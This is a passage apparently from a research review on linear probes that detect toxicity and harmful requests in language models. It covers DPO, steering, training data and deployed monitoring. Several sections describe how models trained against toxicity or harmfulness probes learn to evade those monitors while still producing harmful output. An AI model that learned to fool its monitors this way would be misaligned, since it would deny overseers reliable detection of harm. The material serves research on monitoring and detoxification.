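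There are also reasons to doubt the difference in depth. Bad news lowers the score that Venkatesh measured, and the description of the method doesn't specify whether the "maximum" effect is the largest drop or the highest value. If it is the highest value, the chosen layers would be those where bad news had the least effect. The words that the score counted as negative also included "okay", "noted" and "fine", although two other word lists gave average scores with the same signs.

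Steering the models by adding the good-news direction to their activations on 50 neutral sentences made the next word more positive in 92% to 100% of cases. Adding the bad-news direction had a weak effect in the two Qwen models and the opposite of the expected effect in Llama. Something in the middle layers seems to control positive responses in these models, but there is little evidence for an early detector of bad news.

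### Features the probe uses and features the model uses

A probe's direction can affect the output even if most of what the probe reads does not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this for truth, not sentiment, in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true or false. A probe on layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

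The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and again by how much a slight change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though chance alone would produce fewer than one.

Removing features that were high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. All the outputs were still valid answers. The table compares sets of 16 features with the whole probe direction.

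| What the researchers removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | not given |
| Features high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features to which the output is most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features closest to the probe's direction moved the probe's score three times as much as the shared features did, but changed half as many answers. The shared features may have changed more answers because the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the output. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the features with the highest estimated influence changed only 5.4% of answers.

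The gap was narrower when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then changed 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%. It is also unclear whether the shared features represent truth. Of 90 answers that changed in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False". The model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so the same pattern would appear if these features simply made the model more likely to answer "True". The study covers one layer of one model, but its results resemble those of Palit and colleagues, who found that many features that contributed to a toxicity score had no effect on the next word.

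### What a failed intervention shows

If removing a direction leaves the output unchanged, the model may not use the property, but it may also use it in a way that the intervention missed. For example, in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that encode which category something belongs to, such as dolphins being cetaceans. In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the right category for 80% of organisms, but replacing one category's direction with another's changed the model's preference in only 12% of cases. In Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90% and 65%. The researchers had kept only examples for which each model could name the right category, so Qwen3 14B must have had this information in some usable form that replacing the direction mostly failed to change.

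An intervention can fail to change the output for several reasons. The model may hold the information in other directions or at other tokens, just as Donnelly and Roegiest's classifiers did well without the sentiment unit. Later components that are normally inactive may take over when an earlier one stops working. The intervention may come after the layers that use the property, as Elazar and colleagues suspect for phrase boundaries. The effect may also be too small to change the most likely word, so many researchers report changes in the model's scores as well.

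An intervention that barely changes the output can still show what the model doesn't need. Erasing information about where phrases start from BERT's last layer had almost no effect on word prediction, so BERT doesn't need that information in linear form at that layer for that task. Extending the conclusion to the whole model would require erasing the property at every layer, then training new probes to confirm that it is gone. The same procedure should also damage the output when applied to a property that the model is known to use, as it did for parts of speech.

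When researchers erase a toxicity direction, the output they measure matters as much as the direction they choose. A model can predict most of the words that follow an insult without detecting the insult, so a better test than next-word prediction would measure whether an assistant still objects to the insult after the erasure, and whether it still answers harmless messages as well as before.

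## Experiments that change the model's training

To investigate how a model came to have a sentiment or toxicity direction, researchers train models that differ only in training text or objective, then probe each one. Changing activations shows only whether a trained model uses the direction. If probes decode toxicity better from one model than from another, and the gap exceeds the variation between repeated runs, the change in training caused it. Comparing checkpoints of a single run, as Waldis and colleagues did with OLMo, can't establish that the text or objective caused a difference.

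### Adding toxic text to the training data

Developers often filter toxic text out of a model's training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that this can make a model harder to detoxify later. Their reasoning is that, in superposition, a concept that is rare in the training text may get a direction that overlaps heavily with others. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

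Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. At 0, a researcher could change the concept without affecting any other. At 1, the direction coincides with another concept's direction or its exact opposite.

They first tested the idea on a tiny transformer with a four-dimensional residual stream. Its training text came from three artificial sources with four distinct sequences each, and each sequence counted as a concept. Twelve concept directions must overlap in four dimensions, and a theorem called the Welch bound implies that the largest entanglement is at least √(8/(11 × 4)), or about 0.43. In the trained networks, a typical value was about 0.8. When one source supplied much less text than the others, its concepts were more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank as its share grew.

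For a more realistic test, the researchers trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They used the same amount of C4, a filtered collection of web pages, for every version. They then added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse, in shares that rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The training data totalled between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained each version twice with different random seeds.

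They then ran 8,960 ToxiGen texts through the models and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they trained a linear probe on four fifths of the texts to predict whether people had rated a text as toxic. On the remaining texts, the average accuracy across heads was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the model trained on none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The model trained on 4chan text also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which is useful for steering methods that change only the most accurate heads.

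The gain is small, and the interval may understate the uncertainty, because the hundreds of heads tested aren't independent within a network and each version had only two training runs. The experiment also doesn't show that toxicity itself caused the gain. Forum posts differ from filtered web pages in style and topic, and the model trained on them had 28% more training text. Adding the same amount of polite forum discussion would be a better control.

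It is also unclear whether toxicity became less entangled in OLMo, as it did in the toy model. The evidence from OLMo is probe accuracy, and Klein's experiments showed that accuracy does not reliably indicate how much a probe reacts to other properties.

### Are models trained on toxic text easier to detoxify?

Before detoxification, the models trained on 4chan data wrote more toxic text, but detoxification worked better on them. Li and colleagues steered 30 attention heads at three strengths. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives Perspective's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations, and the models' prediction loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

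| Training text | Treatment | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| C4 only | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
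| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Steering at a given strength damages the 4chan model more than the clean one, so it is fairer to compare rows with similar losses. Medium steering of the 4chan model gives about the same loss as strong steering of the clean model. It leaves less than half as much toxicity on the ToxiGen prompts, but slightly more on RealToxicityPrompts. The DPO results are more convincing because, at nearly the same loss, the 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts is less than half the clean model's. Fine-tuning on example answers gives the 4chan model a much smaller advantage, 25.8 against 28.0.

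Steering worked best when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. Above that share, the steered models became more toxic again, although they stayed less toxic than the clean model. But the unsteered models kept getting better at judging whether a text was toxic as the share of 4chan text rose. The probe comparison covered only 0% and 25%, so it can't show whether decodability also peaked at 10%. Toxic training data may therefore have made toxicity easier to decode and easier to remove without the easier decoding causing the easier removal.

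These experiments are also very small, since large models now train on trillions of tokens. If 1% of a 10-trillion-token dataset were toxic, it would contain 100 billion toxic tokens, about four times the total number of tokens in the largest OLMo run. That might be enough for a model to form a distinct direction for toxicity without anyone deliberately adding toxic data. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share of toxic data by experiment, and they don't recommend 25%.

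*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern for text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems improved models more than just filtering out discussion of misbehaving ones did, though the paper says filtering out especially harmful examples may still be necessary.

Other researchers have reduced toxicity by cleaning the data instead. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), a language model rewrote the toxic passages in a training corpus, which lowered the probability of toxic output from GPT-2 XL from 0.42 to 0.18. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence, which leaves up to three times less toxicity than methods such as DPO. Neither result contradicts Li and colleagues, whose model trained on clean data was also less toxic before detoxification. A direct test would train models on cleaned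 and uncleaned text, then apply the same detoxification to both.

Training data can also change how active an existing representation is. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" latent that becomes active when a model is fine-tuned on incorrect advice. To investigate why, the researchers activated this latent in the original model, without fine-tuning it. The model then predicted the text better in every dataset of incorrect advice and worse in almost every dataset of correct advice. Activating the latent therefore lowers the loss that fine-tuning on incorrect advice minimises, which explains why such training would favour it.

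### What DPO changes inside GPT-2

DPO leaves the original training data alone and adds a new objective. For a prompt x with a preferred continuation y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, it minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))]),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, and β scales the difference. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training doubles the probability of a polite continuation and halves that of an insult. The expression in square brackets rises from 0 to log 4, or about 1.39, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. The loss doesn't mention activations, so any internal change that shifts these probabilities will do.

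Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for that internal change in GPT-2 Medium. The last-layer probe that they used to search the feed-forward blocks had learned from Jigsaw comments and reached 94% accuracy. The output of such a block is a sum over its neurons,

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …,

where mᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is a fixed vector stored in the model's weights. The researchers compared every vᵢ with the probe's direction and kept the 128 most similar. Many of these vectors raise the scores of offensive words. One favours swear words, for example, and another favours words like "arrogant" and "delusional". Subtracting just one of the vectors from the last layer's activations lowered the average toxicity of continuations from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245.

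DPO lowered the model's toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the toxic vectors. All of the model's parameters kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. The toxic neurons became less active because many small changes across the layers had shifted the residual stream away from the values that activate them. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the ability to write toxic text without removing it. They also showed that such training can be undone.

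The training data may have strengthened the link between the probe and the effects of DPO. To create the toxic half of each pair, the researchers steered GPT-2 towards text that their probe would score as toxic. DPO therefore taught the model to avoid whatever that probe detects. Toxic text written by people might have changed the model differently. Several later studies reused the same pairs.

*Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?* (2024) trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. Training raised the average sentiment score of the model's output from 0.27 to 0.80. The researchers then compared the model's internal mechanisms before and after training to see whether it too had only learned to avoid certain vectors.

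### A change spread over most neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that the toxic neurons explain only a small part of what DPO does. Their team, which includes Lee, studied GPT-2 Medium and three newer models. For every feed-forward neuron, they measured the shift along the direction w of a toxicity probe:

Δᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ − mᵢ′vᵢ′) · w/‖w‖,

where the primes mark values after DPO. A positive Δ means that the neuron now pushes the residual stream less towards toxicity. Suppose that a neuron's vector has a projection of 2 on the probe's direction and DPO lowers its activation from 0.5 to 0.4. Then Δ is 0.2. A neuron whose vector has a projection of −2 contributes the same 0.2 if its activation rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

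Between 52% and 58% of the neurons had a positive Δ, and almost all the others had a negative one. DPO's effect along the probe's direction is therefore the difference between two large sums that mostly cancel.

To measure how much particular neurons matter, the researchers set those neurons' activations in the original model to their average values after DPO and left the other neurons unchanged. The table gives the toxicity of the resulting text, as scored by Detoxify.

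| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 neurons closest to the probe | All neurons with a positive Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 neurons closest to the probe's direction account for 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 and 16.5% in Mistral, but only about 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. This is good evidence against the original explanation, especially in the newer models.

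The last column is weaker evidence for the new explanation. The researchers copied only the changes that reduced the projection onto the toxic direction, which guaranteed a net reduction. Random changes would also reduce the projection for about half the neurons, and copying only those changes would lower it overall. Repeating the procedure with a model fine-tuned on something unrelated to toxicity would show how much of the effect is specific to DPO.

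Yang and colleagues also reduced toxicity without training. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, lowering the contribution of vectors that point towards toxicity and raising that of vectors that point away from it. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, but the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals less closely. AurA makes much larger changes to the neurons that best detect toxicity.

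The analysis assumes that toxicity is a single direction. When the researchers tried three directions in GPT-2, most vectors no longer fitted neatly into "toxic" and "anti-toxic" groups, because a vector could point towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another.

### English training, seventeen languages

DPO training on English text can also reduce toxicity in other languages, which suggests that it does more than teach a model to avoid English swear words. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained several multilingual models on Lee and colleagues' English pairs and tested them in 17 languages. In mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. In Llama 3 8B it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The drop may have been smaller because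 the researchers trained under 2% of the larger models' parameters.

They used an English probe to look for the neurons responsible for toxicity in mGPT. The probe's validation accuracy was 94%, but labelling every comment harmless would have scored about 90%. Its AUROC on separate test comments was 0.86. Of the 100 neurons whose output vectors were closest to the probe's direction, 36 were active on average when the model continued toxic English prompts. Some of these neurons' output vectors promote related words in several languages, such as words for sex in English, Russian and Spanish. Lowering the activations of all 36 neurons reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032.

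Li, Yong and Bach got a large effect from 36 neurons, while Yang and colleagues found that 256 explain little of DPO's effect. These results are compatible because Li, Yong and Bach chose how far to push the neurons, whereas Yang and colleagues moved them only as far as DPO had. A few neurons can be enough to control toxicity even if DPO mostly works through others.

The benefit of English training was smallest for Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the languages with the least text in mGPT's training data. Across languages, the reduction in toxicity correlated at 0.73 with how well the model's activations matched sentences to their English translations. This fits the idea that the neurons respond more to toxic content in languages that the model represents more like English.

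### Where to place the probe after training

Training can leave a concept decodable at some tokens but not others. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters on harmless data, which made many of them refuse fewer harmful requests. A probe fitted before the fine-tuning still separated harmful from harmless requests when applied to the tokens of the request. Applying it to the last token of the template around the request wrongly suggested that the distinction was disappearing.

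*Represented but misread* (2026) reports the same pattern for authorship. After post-training, probes trained on the base model still worked at the tokens of the text, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. A researcher who probes only the last token of a detoxified model could therefore mistake a change in how the model responds for a loss of information about toxicity.

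### Training a model against its own toxicity probe

A probe can also supply the training signal, but a measure may stop being a good measure once it becomes a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The model might learn to write less toxic text, or to write the same text with activations that the probe no longer classifies as toxic.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used toxicity probes to fine-tune a version of Gemma 3 1B without alignment training. They had the model respond to toxic news comments and trained probes on the average activations of its responses, with labels from Detoxify. Then they generated five responses to each of 10,000 comments and used DPO to train the model to prefer the response with the lowest probe score over the one with the highest. In a comparison run, they chose the responses using Detoxify scores instead. After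 fine-tuning, they tested the probes used in DPO, other probes trained beforehand but not used in DPO, and new probes trained on the fine-tuned model's activations.

| What chose the responses | Toxic responses | Target probes (AUROC) | Unused older probes | Fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

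Before training, 23% of the responses were toxic. Training against probes reduced toxicity, but probes could still decode it easily, even those used as the training target.

Surprisingly, decodability seemed to fall more when Detoxify chose the responses. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's preferences encourages the model to keep the features the probe detects. But once the probe has chosen the pairs, the DPO loss depends only on the texts, so the model receives no direct signal about its activations. The fresh probes' low score also doesn't show that the model lost information, because older linear probes still reached 0.866 on the same model. The fresh probes may have scored low because they had fewer toxic responses to learn from. If they trained on 500 responses, as the original probes did, about 55 would have been toxic, compared with about 115 before DPO. The study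 used one random seed and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 15% is four responses.

Wehner and Fritz's second method trains against the probe more directly. They fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's predicted probability of toxicity to the loss, so training could change the activations to lower that probability. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic responses from 22% to 38%, and the penalty limited the rise to 35%. When the penalty used one probe, that probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning. Newly trained probes reached 0.973, so toxicity could still be decoded from the activations.

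AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it can also stay high when a monitor fails in practice. If training lowers the scores of toxic responses from 0.9 to 0.4 and those of harmless ones from 0.3 to 0.1, a monitor with its threshold at 0.5 misses every toxic response. Wehner and Fritz think their penalty mostly shifted the scores in this way. If so, resetting the threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

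Evasion was much clearer in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which concerns compliance with harmful requests. The researchers trained Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused such requests. When the probes stayed fixed, the models learned to satisfy them completely, but their harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, harmfulness fell substantially, although the models still rarely refused. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Many other answers were garbled.

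New linear probes on these models had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, close to the 0.88 and 0.89 before training. The models' activations evidently still differed between harmful and harmless answers. But the researchers tested the probes on a fixed collection of labelled answers, not on what the trained models wrote. Testing whether a probe would detect the harm that remained in the models' own output would require labels for that output. Wehner and Fritz did test their probes on the model's own responses, but they say they can't tell whether training removed toxic reasoning or only kept it out of the text.

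In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) try to make toxicity undecodable. During training, a small network called a discriminator learns to predict from each token's activations whether the token belongs to a toxic continuation, and the language model learns to make it fail. A second part of the loss keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to those of the original model. In GPT-2 Small, the method lowered average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.51 to 0.19 and barely changed perplexity on Wikipedia text. It also changed the neurons most aligned with the toxic direction much more than DPO did.

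These changes don't establish that the model has erased toxicity, because the training targets the same discriminator that measures the result. As with Wang and colleagues' toxic subspace, showing erasure would require newly trained probes to fail to detect toxicity, including some more powerful than the discriminator.

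## Tests on unfamiliar text and in deployed monitoring

Held-out texts usually come from the same collection as the training texts, so they share its topics, style and rater habits. A probe that detects toxicity or sentiment itself should also work on text from other sources. Researchers test this by training a probe on one dataset, language or format and scoring it on another. The test is harder when companies use probes to monitor real conversations.

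### Transfer across datasets, languages and formats

Keeman's emotion probes carried over fairly well to new kinds of text, as did the sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues found. But Shah and colleagues' probes for harmful requests lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar datasets.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested how well probes for harassment and violence, two concepts close to toxicity, transfer to unfamiliar kinds of text. They used activations from a version of GPT-4o and 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for OpenAI. They trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, then ran a similar test between single messages and longer conversations, for a total of four tests.

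Tillman and Mossing compared an ordinary probe on the last token with "prompted probing", which adds a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and reads the activations where the model is about to answer. Among probes that did equally well on familiar text, the prompted ones did at least as well as the ordinary ones on unfamiliar text in all four tests. Probes on sparse autoencoder latents did worse than the ordinary ones in two of the tests. Tillman and Mossing also probed film reviews for sentiment, but they tested transfer to unfamiliar text only for harassment and violence.

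Some probes scored higher on the unfamiliar texts than on the familiar ones, which Tillman and Mossing attribute to differences in how hard the two test sets are. Such differences can also lower a probe's score. Training another probe on the new kind of text would show how much of the drop comes from poor transfer and how much from harder texts.

A natural test for implicit toxicity would be to train a probe on Civil Comments and score it on ToxiGen. However, many of ToxiGen's toxic labels are doubtful, so even a perfect probe might appear to fail.

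### Do the probes learn surface patterns?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes for harmful requests mostly learn the wording of their training sets. (This is not the Wang who looked for a toxic subspace in BERT.) A harmful request needn't be toxic, but the argument would apply to toxicity probes too. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on the last token's activations in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training texts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested the classifiers on harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench and harmless ones from Dolly, none of which was used in training. The table shows three of the models.

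| Model | Harmful training texts | Accuracy on familiar sets | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged | Dolly wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
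| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 30.5% | 43.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 11.0% |

In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless texts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. A badly placed threshold can't be the only reason these probes missed harmful texts, because a probe that scored harmful texts above harmless ones would flag at least as large a share of the harmful texts at any threshold.

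Grammatical form is a more likely cause. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of instructions, so a probe could separate the two sets by learning to tell questions from instructions. It would then miss the harmful requests in AdvBench, because they are also instructions.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests but keep their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless copies. After GPT-4o reworded the copies, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. This suggests that the probes respond to phrasing, but Wang and colleagues did not test reworded versions of the original harmful requests. If the probes classified those as harmless too, rewording would make any text look harmless. If the probes still flagged them, they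 would have to be detecting something besides phrasing.

The paper has two other pieces of evidence. A word-count classifier nearly matched the probes on familiar sets, and the probes raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process. The word-count result shows that the familiar test was easy, but it doesn't show that the probes passed it by counting words.

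When asked directly, three of the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the requests in AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly, so they could make the distinction that the probes missed. This makes the choice of training texts a more plausible explanation for the probes' failure than the activations, although the question may have caused the models to compute something they otherwise wouldn't.

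Probes transfer much better when their training texts are similar in form. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, published in April 2026, used only 100 requests from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca, all of them instructions. AdvBench's requests all end in a full stop and Alpaca's usually don't. That difference alone separates the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99, so the study first removed the final punctuation. The resulting directions ranked HarmBench texts above unseen Alpaca texts with an average AUROC of 0.961 across 12 small models.

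They scored even higher, at 0.979, when the harmless texts came from XSTest, the set with the Python question. This is surprising because XSTest's harmless prompts are meant to resemble harmful ones. Many of them are questions, so grammatical form may have helped here as well.

### A reply that improves the probe

David and Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, respond to this criticism in *Prompted to Discriminate* with broader training and a form of prompted probing. They collected 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious messages, and tested each probe on a dataset excluded from its training. After each message, they added a 29-token instruction to classify the message as malicious or benign, and read the activations at the end of the instruction. They then restored the model's earlier state so that the instruction didn't change its reply.

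Without the instruction, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an average AUROC of 0.90 on unseen datasets and 0.81 on HarmBench. Broad training had therefore already prevented the kind of collapse that Wang and colleagues found. The instruction raised these figures to 0.94 and 0.91. It improved the Gemma probe about as much on average, but hardly improved the Qwen probe, which was already close to the maximum.

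On Llama, the probe ranked messages almost as well when the instruction named the classes "A" and "B" and didn't mention malice, so vocabulary about attacks in the instruction can't explain the better ranking. But at a strict threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless messages, the probe caught 51% of malicious ones with the real class names, 22% with "A" and "B", and 31% without an instruction.

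A request to classify is the kind of instructional pattern that Wang and colleagues warn about, so David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. The harmless messages also came mostly from ordinary chat and instruction datasets, so the results are less informative about harmless messages that look dangerous.

### Why a high AUROC can mislead when toxic text is rare

Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are toxic, and a monitor catches 90% of the toxic messages and flags 5% of the harmless ones.

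| | Toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alerts (1.8%) are correct. If the scores of toxic and harmless messages follow normal distributions with equal variance, this monitor has an AUROC of 0.98. To catch the same 90 toxic messages with half of its alerts correct, it would need a false-alarm rate of 0.09% instead of 5%.

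AUROC is a poor measure of performance at false-alarm rates below 1%. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of toxic texts caught against the share of harmless texts flagged (the false-alarm rate), and rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the horizontal axis. A monitor that caught no toxic texts at false-alarm rates below 1% and all of them at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.99.

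In the April 2026 study, ShieldGemma 9B, a safety classifier from Google and not a probe, had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate. On the 100,000 messages above, it would produce 30 correct alerts and 999 wrong ones. The study's own probes had a smaller gap between AUROC and detection rate. Two ways of fitting a direction had average AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.975, but they caught 80% and 71% of harmful requests at the same false-alarm rate.

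The true-positive rate at one strict threshold is noisy. The study had 750 harmless test texts, so its 1% threshold depended on the seven or eight that scored highest. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) reduces the noise by measuring the area under the ROC curve for false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, with those rates on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1% to 1% therefore counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

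### Two pooling methods, two directions

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* also compared directions from two pooling methods in four instruction-tuned models with about a billion parameters or fewer. One method took the largest value of each activation over the tokens of the request, and the other used the activations at the last token of the chat template surrounding the request. At the same layer, the two directions were on average 73° apart, but each detected harmful intent with an average AUROC of 0.99.

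The comparison also mixed two fitting methods, since only the last-token direction was a difference of means. Another result from the study suggests that this hardly matters. When the researchers removed the component along the last-token direction from the difference of means for the largest values, 89% to 98% of that vector's length remained. The fraction that remains is the sine of the angle between the two directions, so they were still roughly 63° to 79° apart even though both were fitted in the same way.

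The directions were also largely independent in practice. When the researchers removed the last-token direction and refit a probe on the largest values, its AUROC barely changed. The same removal lowered the AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40 on the last token's own activations. Yet each direction still scored at least 0.91 on the other method's activations.

It would therefore be misleading to call either one "the harmfulness direction". Researchers who describe a direction should specify the model, layer, tokens, pooling and fitting method, and report how much the direction varies with the prompts and samples used to build it. It isn't possible to tell from the study whether its two directions reflect one feature or several. Max pooling also creates vectors that may never occur in the model, because each value can come from a different token. A direction that separates such vectors is useful for detection,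 but it's unclear what adding it to a single token's activations would mean.

Directions can also change when a company updates its model. In three of four model families, a direction fitted before instruction tuning worked almost as well afterwards. In Gemma 3 1B, tuning rotated the direction by 73°. The old direction's AUROC on the tuned model was still 0.92, but it caught only 18% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate, while a newly fitted one caught 75%. A company that checked only the AUROC after an update could miss most of this drop in detection.

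### Reading toxicity from the first word of the reply

*Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) introduced Moderation Using LLM Introspection (MULI), which detects toxic prompts from the model's output scores rather than from a hidden layer. It uses the logits for the first token of the reply, which are the scores the model gives to every possible token before it picks one. Models tend to refuse toxic prompts, so these scores differ between toxic and harmless prompts even when the model ends up answering. MULI fits a logistic regression to the logits, with a penalty that leaves only some tokens with nonzero weights.

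This is close to an ordinary probe. If h is the final activation vector and E is the matrix that converts it into logits, a weighted sum of the logits is

u·(Eh) = (Eᵀu)·h,

which is a projection of h onto the direction Eᵀu. A linear classifier on unmodified logits is therefore a linear probe on the last layer, limited to directions that a few tokens can express.

Hu and colleagues designed MULI because existing detectors caught few toxic prompts at low false-alarm rates, and they report that it outperformed the best of them on several measures. Because MULI relies on the start of the reply, it may respond to the model's tendency to refuse as well as to toxicity. Models tend to refuse toxic prompts, but they can also refuse harmless ones. A test of whether MULI detects toxicity itself would need harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses.

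### Probes compared with separate classifiers

A company can also monitor conversations with a second language model that reads the text, but this is expensive. The 2025 Anthropic study measured how large the second model has to be to perform as well as a probe. The study looked for requests for information about biological weapons, so its results apply to toxicity only by analogy. The researchers trained probes and separate classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and tested them on unfamiliar ones, including some people had written to get past other safeguards.

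The probes' performance depended on pooling. A probe that averaged the activations over all tokens did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which cost 0.6% as much to run as the monitored model. Two other probes performed better than a classifier that cost 2% and worse than one that cost 9%. One of them used the last token of an added question. The other scored each token separately and kept a running average,

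aₜ = 0.5·sₜ + 0.5·aₜ₋₁,

where sₜ is the score of token t. The text's score is the highest value that aₜ reaches, so a short harmful passage still counts in a long prompt.

Retraining only the final layer of the monitored model, which takes more compute than a probe, slightly outperformed a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size. This suggests that the large model's activations already contain much of what a classifier needs. But a separate model using a few percent of the compute could learn the same distinction from the text, so the advantage of probes here is mainly that they need less compute.

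### Probes in production

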